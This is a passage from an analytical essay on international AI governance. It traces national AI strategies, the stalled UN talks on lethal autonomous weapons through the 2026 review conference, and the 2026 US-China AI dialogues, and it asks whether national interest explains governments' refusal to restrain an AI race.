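Governments described their interests in AI at length in 2017 and 2018, usually for reasons unrelated to the researchers. Canada released the first national AI strategy in March 2017, two months after the Asilomar AI Principles. Dutton (2018) reviewed 18 national strategies in *Building an AI World*, a report for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Industrialisation, meaning help for companies to develop and use AI, was the top priority in eight, and scientific research in seven.

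In July 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI. According to HolonIQ's *50 National AI Strategies*, the Chinese government aimed to build an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, with related industries worth ten times as much. The plan also covered ethical norms and security.

On 1 September 2017 President Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. In the summary of its National Defense Strategy, published in January 2018, the US Department of Defense listed AI and autonomy among the technologies that would let the United States "fight and win the wars of the future".

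Smaller powers wanted AI too. By early 2020, all 15 of the world's largest economies had an AI strategy or were preparing one (Kung 2020, *Building an AI World*, second edition). Many national initiatives focused on productivity and competitiveness, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*.

These documents are independent evidence of what governments wanted, because governments did not write them to justify rejecting the norms. They are weaker evidence about whether governments would have accepted restraint. Almost any government would promote a promising industry, and Principle 5 would have allowed that. Putin was speaking to students, not announcing a policy. Wanting to lead in AI also doesn't show that a government had considered and rejected mutual restraint.

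### Autonomous weapons as a test

The appeal for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons had a UN forum, a public campaign and supportive governments, all of which Principle 5 lacked. Diplomats from the main military powers attended the talks for years, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain their refusal to accept a treaty.

The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and first met to do so in May 2014. For three years they held informal meetings of up to a week, with no power to negotiate. Formal talks in a group of government experts began in November 2017.

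By November 2018, according to campaigners, 28 states wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Pakistan had been the first, in 2013, and the others included Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Cuba and Ghana. Campaigners also counted China, but that April Chinese diplomats had supported a ban only on using such weapons, which would leave China free to develop them.

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty to ensure meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia opposed this. American diplomats had argued in a working paper that year that autonomy could protect civilians, for example in munitions that hit targets more accurately or deactivate themselves. Russian diplomats had complained in 2017 that there were no working examples of the weapons to discuss, and that restrictions might hold back civilian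 technology. Britain considered existing law sufficient.

In November 2019 the member states adopted 11 guiding principles. The states affirmed that international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. They also agreed not to hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The principles were a commitment with other states, the fourth of the five steps of uptake, but none of them included a demand to avoid an arms race. The OECD's governments had left out the same demand six months earlier.

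The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years. The Japan Times reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any progress towards binding rules at the December 2021 conference.

### How one state can stop a treaty

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a proposal passes only if no member formally objects. A member that dislikes a proposal can let it through by staying silent, but any one of the convention's 128 members can block treaty negotiations, even if the other 127 want them.

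The consensus rule let the objections of a few states decide the outcome for everyone, but it doesn't explain why any state objected. It also doesn't always prevent agreement. In 1995 the members banned blinding laser weapons before armies had put them into general use. They gave up little by doing so, because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide missiles.

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes a possible way round the rule for states that want a treaty. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose negotiations on a new protocol, an additional treaty attached to the convention. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the members for their views, and if a majority, at least 65, agree, he must convene a conference open to every state. By August 2026, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of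 the experts' draft, so there seemed to be enough support. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus, so an objector that attended might still be able to block it.

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as the states that banned landmines in 1997 did. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. If they also refused to join a treaty on autonomous weapons, it could still discourage other states from using the weapons, but it would not prevent an arms race between the three.

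### The 2026 review conference

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group of experts agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a possible instrument. The elements included a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and a requirement for human judgement and control. The experts did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding.

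Diplomats explained their positions at a preparatory meeting the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript whose exact wording may contain errors. The states that were content to continue without a commitment to negotiate binding rules gave these reasons:

- **Russia** saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. It considered existing humanitarian law fully applicable, thought the weapons could reduce the harm that war causes, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.
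- **India** did not want rules to impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. It also pointed out that states face different security situations.
- **The United States** thought the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies, and suggested that states voluntarily tell each other about their practice.
- **South Korea** wanted all the major states to stay in the process, and warned that separate efforts elsewhere would weaken it.

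China supported further development of rules and asked for a mandate that every member could accept. Japan wanted rules that balanced humanitarian and security concerns.

Austria, Switzerland, South Africa and Panama wanted negotiations to begin. The Austrian delegate complained that a few states had forced major changes to the experts' text at the last minute, and argued that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Panama proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat itself. South Africa nevertheless opposed moving the talks to another forum, because the CCW brings together states with different security interests.

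The review conference met in Geneva in November. According to the Turkish news channel Anews, it gave the experts a new mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding. The major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, but the resolution is not binding.

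Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", but the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The mandate does go further than the previous one, because the experts must now develop an instrument, whereas before they only had to list what it might contain.

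However, the instrument is meant to address how humanitarian law applies to the weapons. Such rules govern how an army may use a weapon, but might not limit how many it builds or how quickly. Even if states make the instrument binding in 2028, it might do little to prevent the arms race that the researchers warned about in 2015.

### Is the explanation circular?

None of these governments said that it wanted an advantage over its rivals. Treating the reasons they gave as a cover for that aim easily becomes circular, because we infer a state's interest from its refusal and then explain the refusal by the interest. Such an argument can't be proved wrong, since if the United States had accepted a treaty, we could say just as confidently that a treaty had been in its interest.

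A better approach is to predict each state's position from independent evidence, such as the weapons it was already developing. This works fairly well for 2018. The United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea were all developing weapons with some autonomy and all opposed negotiations, while most of the 28 states that wanted a ban had no comparable programmes. China had such programmes too, and its proposal to ban only the use of the weapons, not their development, would have let them continue.

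National interest explains Japan's behaviour less well. Japan had told other CCW members that it had no plans to build fully autonomous lethal weapons, yet it helped block progress in 2021. Perhaps Japan depends on American protection and so has an interest in the strength of American weapons. But if we widen the meaning of interest whenever a state behaves unexpectedly, no behaviour could count against the explanation.

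The reasons that states gave also favour national interest over a lack of enforcement as the explanation, at least for Russia and for weapons. The test-ban negotiators had argued about inspections, but in September 2026 Russia, India and the United States did not object that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be impossible to verify. Russia described the weapons as beneficial, which suggests that it would oppose a ban even if it trusted everyone to keep it.

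Officials may also sincerely believe that the weapons will spare civilians. If so, their dispute with the campaigners is partly about facts, and evidence from the battlefield could change their minds even if their interests stayed the same.

### Could governments have seen their interests differently?

Even a state that follows its interests has to decide what they are. Soviet leaders had wanted a defence against missiles, and Evangelista argues that scientists helped persuade them they would be safer without one. British institutions disagreed about AI in 2018. The Lords committee thought a more cooperative direction would serve Britain, and the government replied with its plans to be a global leader. The country's wealth and security were the same for both, so those conditions alone can't explain the government's choice.

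In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave, the former diplomat who attended the 2017 conference, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who then ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, warned that talk of a race was dangerous even if no race was under way. It could make governments more fearful and less willing to cooperate, and so start a race. There was a precedent in the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was in fact ahead, but the claim helped to justify a large build-up.

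Governments heard plenty of this kind of talk about AI. In *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, New (2018) wrote that the United States led the world in AI "but it may not be for long". The researchers may have added to it. In 2015 they had called an arms race in autonomous weapons virtually inevitable if any major power pushed ahead, and an official who believed them could have decided that the country should start early.

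It is hard to show that this talk changed any government's policy. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment, an article in favour of staying ahead of China made no clear difference to what Americans wanted, although every participant had already read that a race was beginning. Defence ministries also had reasons unrelated to this talk for wanting AI, such as keeping soldiers out of danger.

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer put more of the blame for the lack of a weapons treaty on the campaigners. They argued that the campaign had copied its strategy from successful campaigns against weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and that this strategy did not suit autonomous weapons. A treaty can define and ban an object such as a landmine, but autonomy is a function that an army can add to a drone, a ship or a missile, and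 some air-defence systems already have it.

Rosert and Sauer also criticised the campaign's reliance on the argument that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, which Walsh had made in 2017. This argument gets weaker as the technology improves, and the United States had an easy reply to it in 2018, when its diplomats claimed that autonomy could make weapons more accurate. Rosert and Sauer preferred to argue that leaving a decision to kill to a machine violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also thought campaigners should ask for a duty to keep all weapons under human control rather than a ban on one category.

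The later talks partly support Rosert and Sauer's criticism. Human control became central, and by 2026 even Russia and the United States had accepted language about it, but both reportedly still opposed negotiating a binding treaty. The new framing may have changed what governments would say about the weapons more than what binding limits they would accept. Or it may have come too late, after governments had invested in the technology and settled their positions. The criticism is about the weapons campaign and does not explain why governments ignored the norm against racing to build advanced AI.

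### Talks between the United States and China

Restraint by the United States and China would matter most in a race to build advanced AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but reached no agreement. In September 2026 the two countries held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

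President Xi visited Washington later that month. The two governments then announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A Chinese spokesperson welcomed the talks but said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

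The incident channel would let one government warn the other if, for example, an AI agent broke into computers in its territory. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

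Neither the dialogue nor the channel requires anyone to slow down. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries would work together on risks while competing for supremacy in AI. He also said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that in September President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

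Trump's remark is unusually direct evidence for the national interest explanation, because he gave the country's lead as his reason for refusing restraint. But it reflects his administration in 2026 and does not show how governments reasoned in 2018. Other American politicians judge the country's interests differently. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

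Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

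If the understanding holds, it shows that rivals can agree on something close to the researchers' demand for human control of weapons. The understanding also fits the national interest explanation, because commanders give up little by staying in charge of AI, and Bessent stressed that both countries would continue to compete.

The two governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). It is unclear whether it took place, and there seemed to be no public report of it by 4 December.
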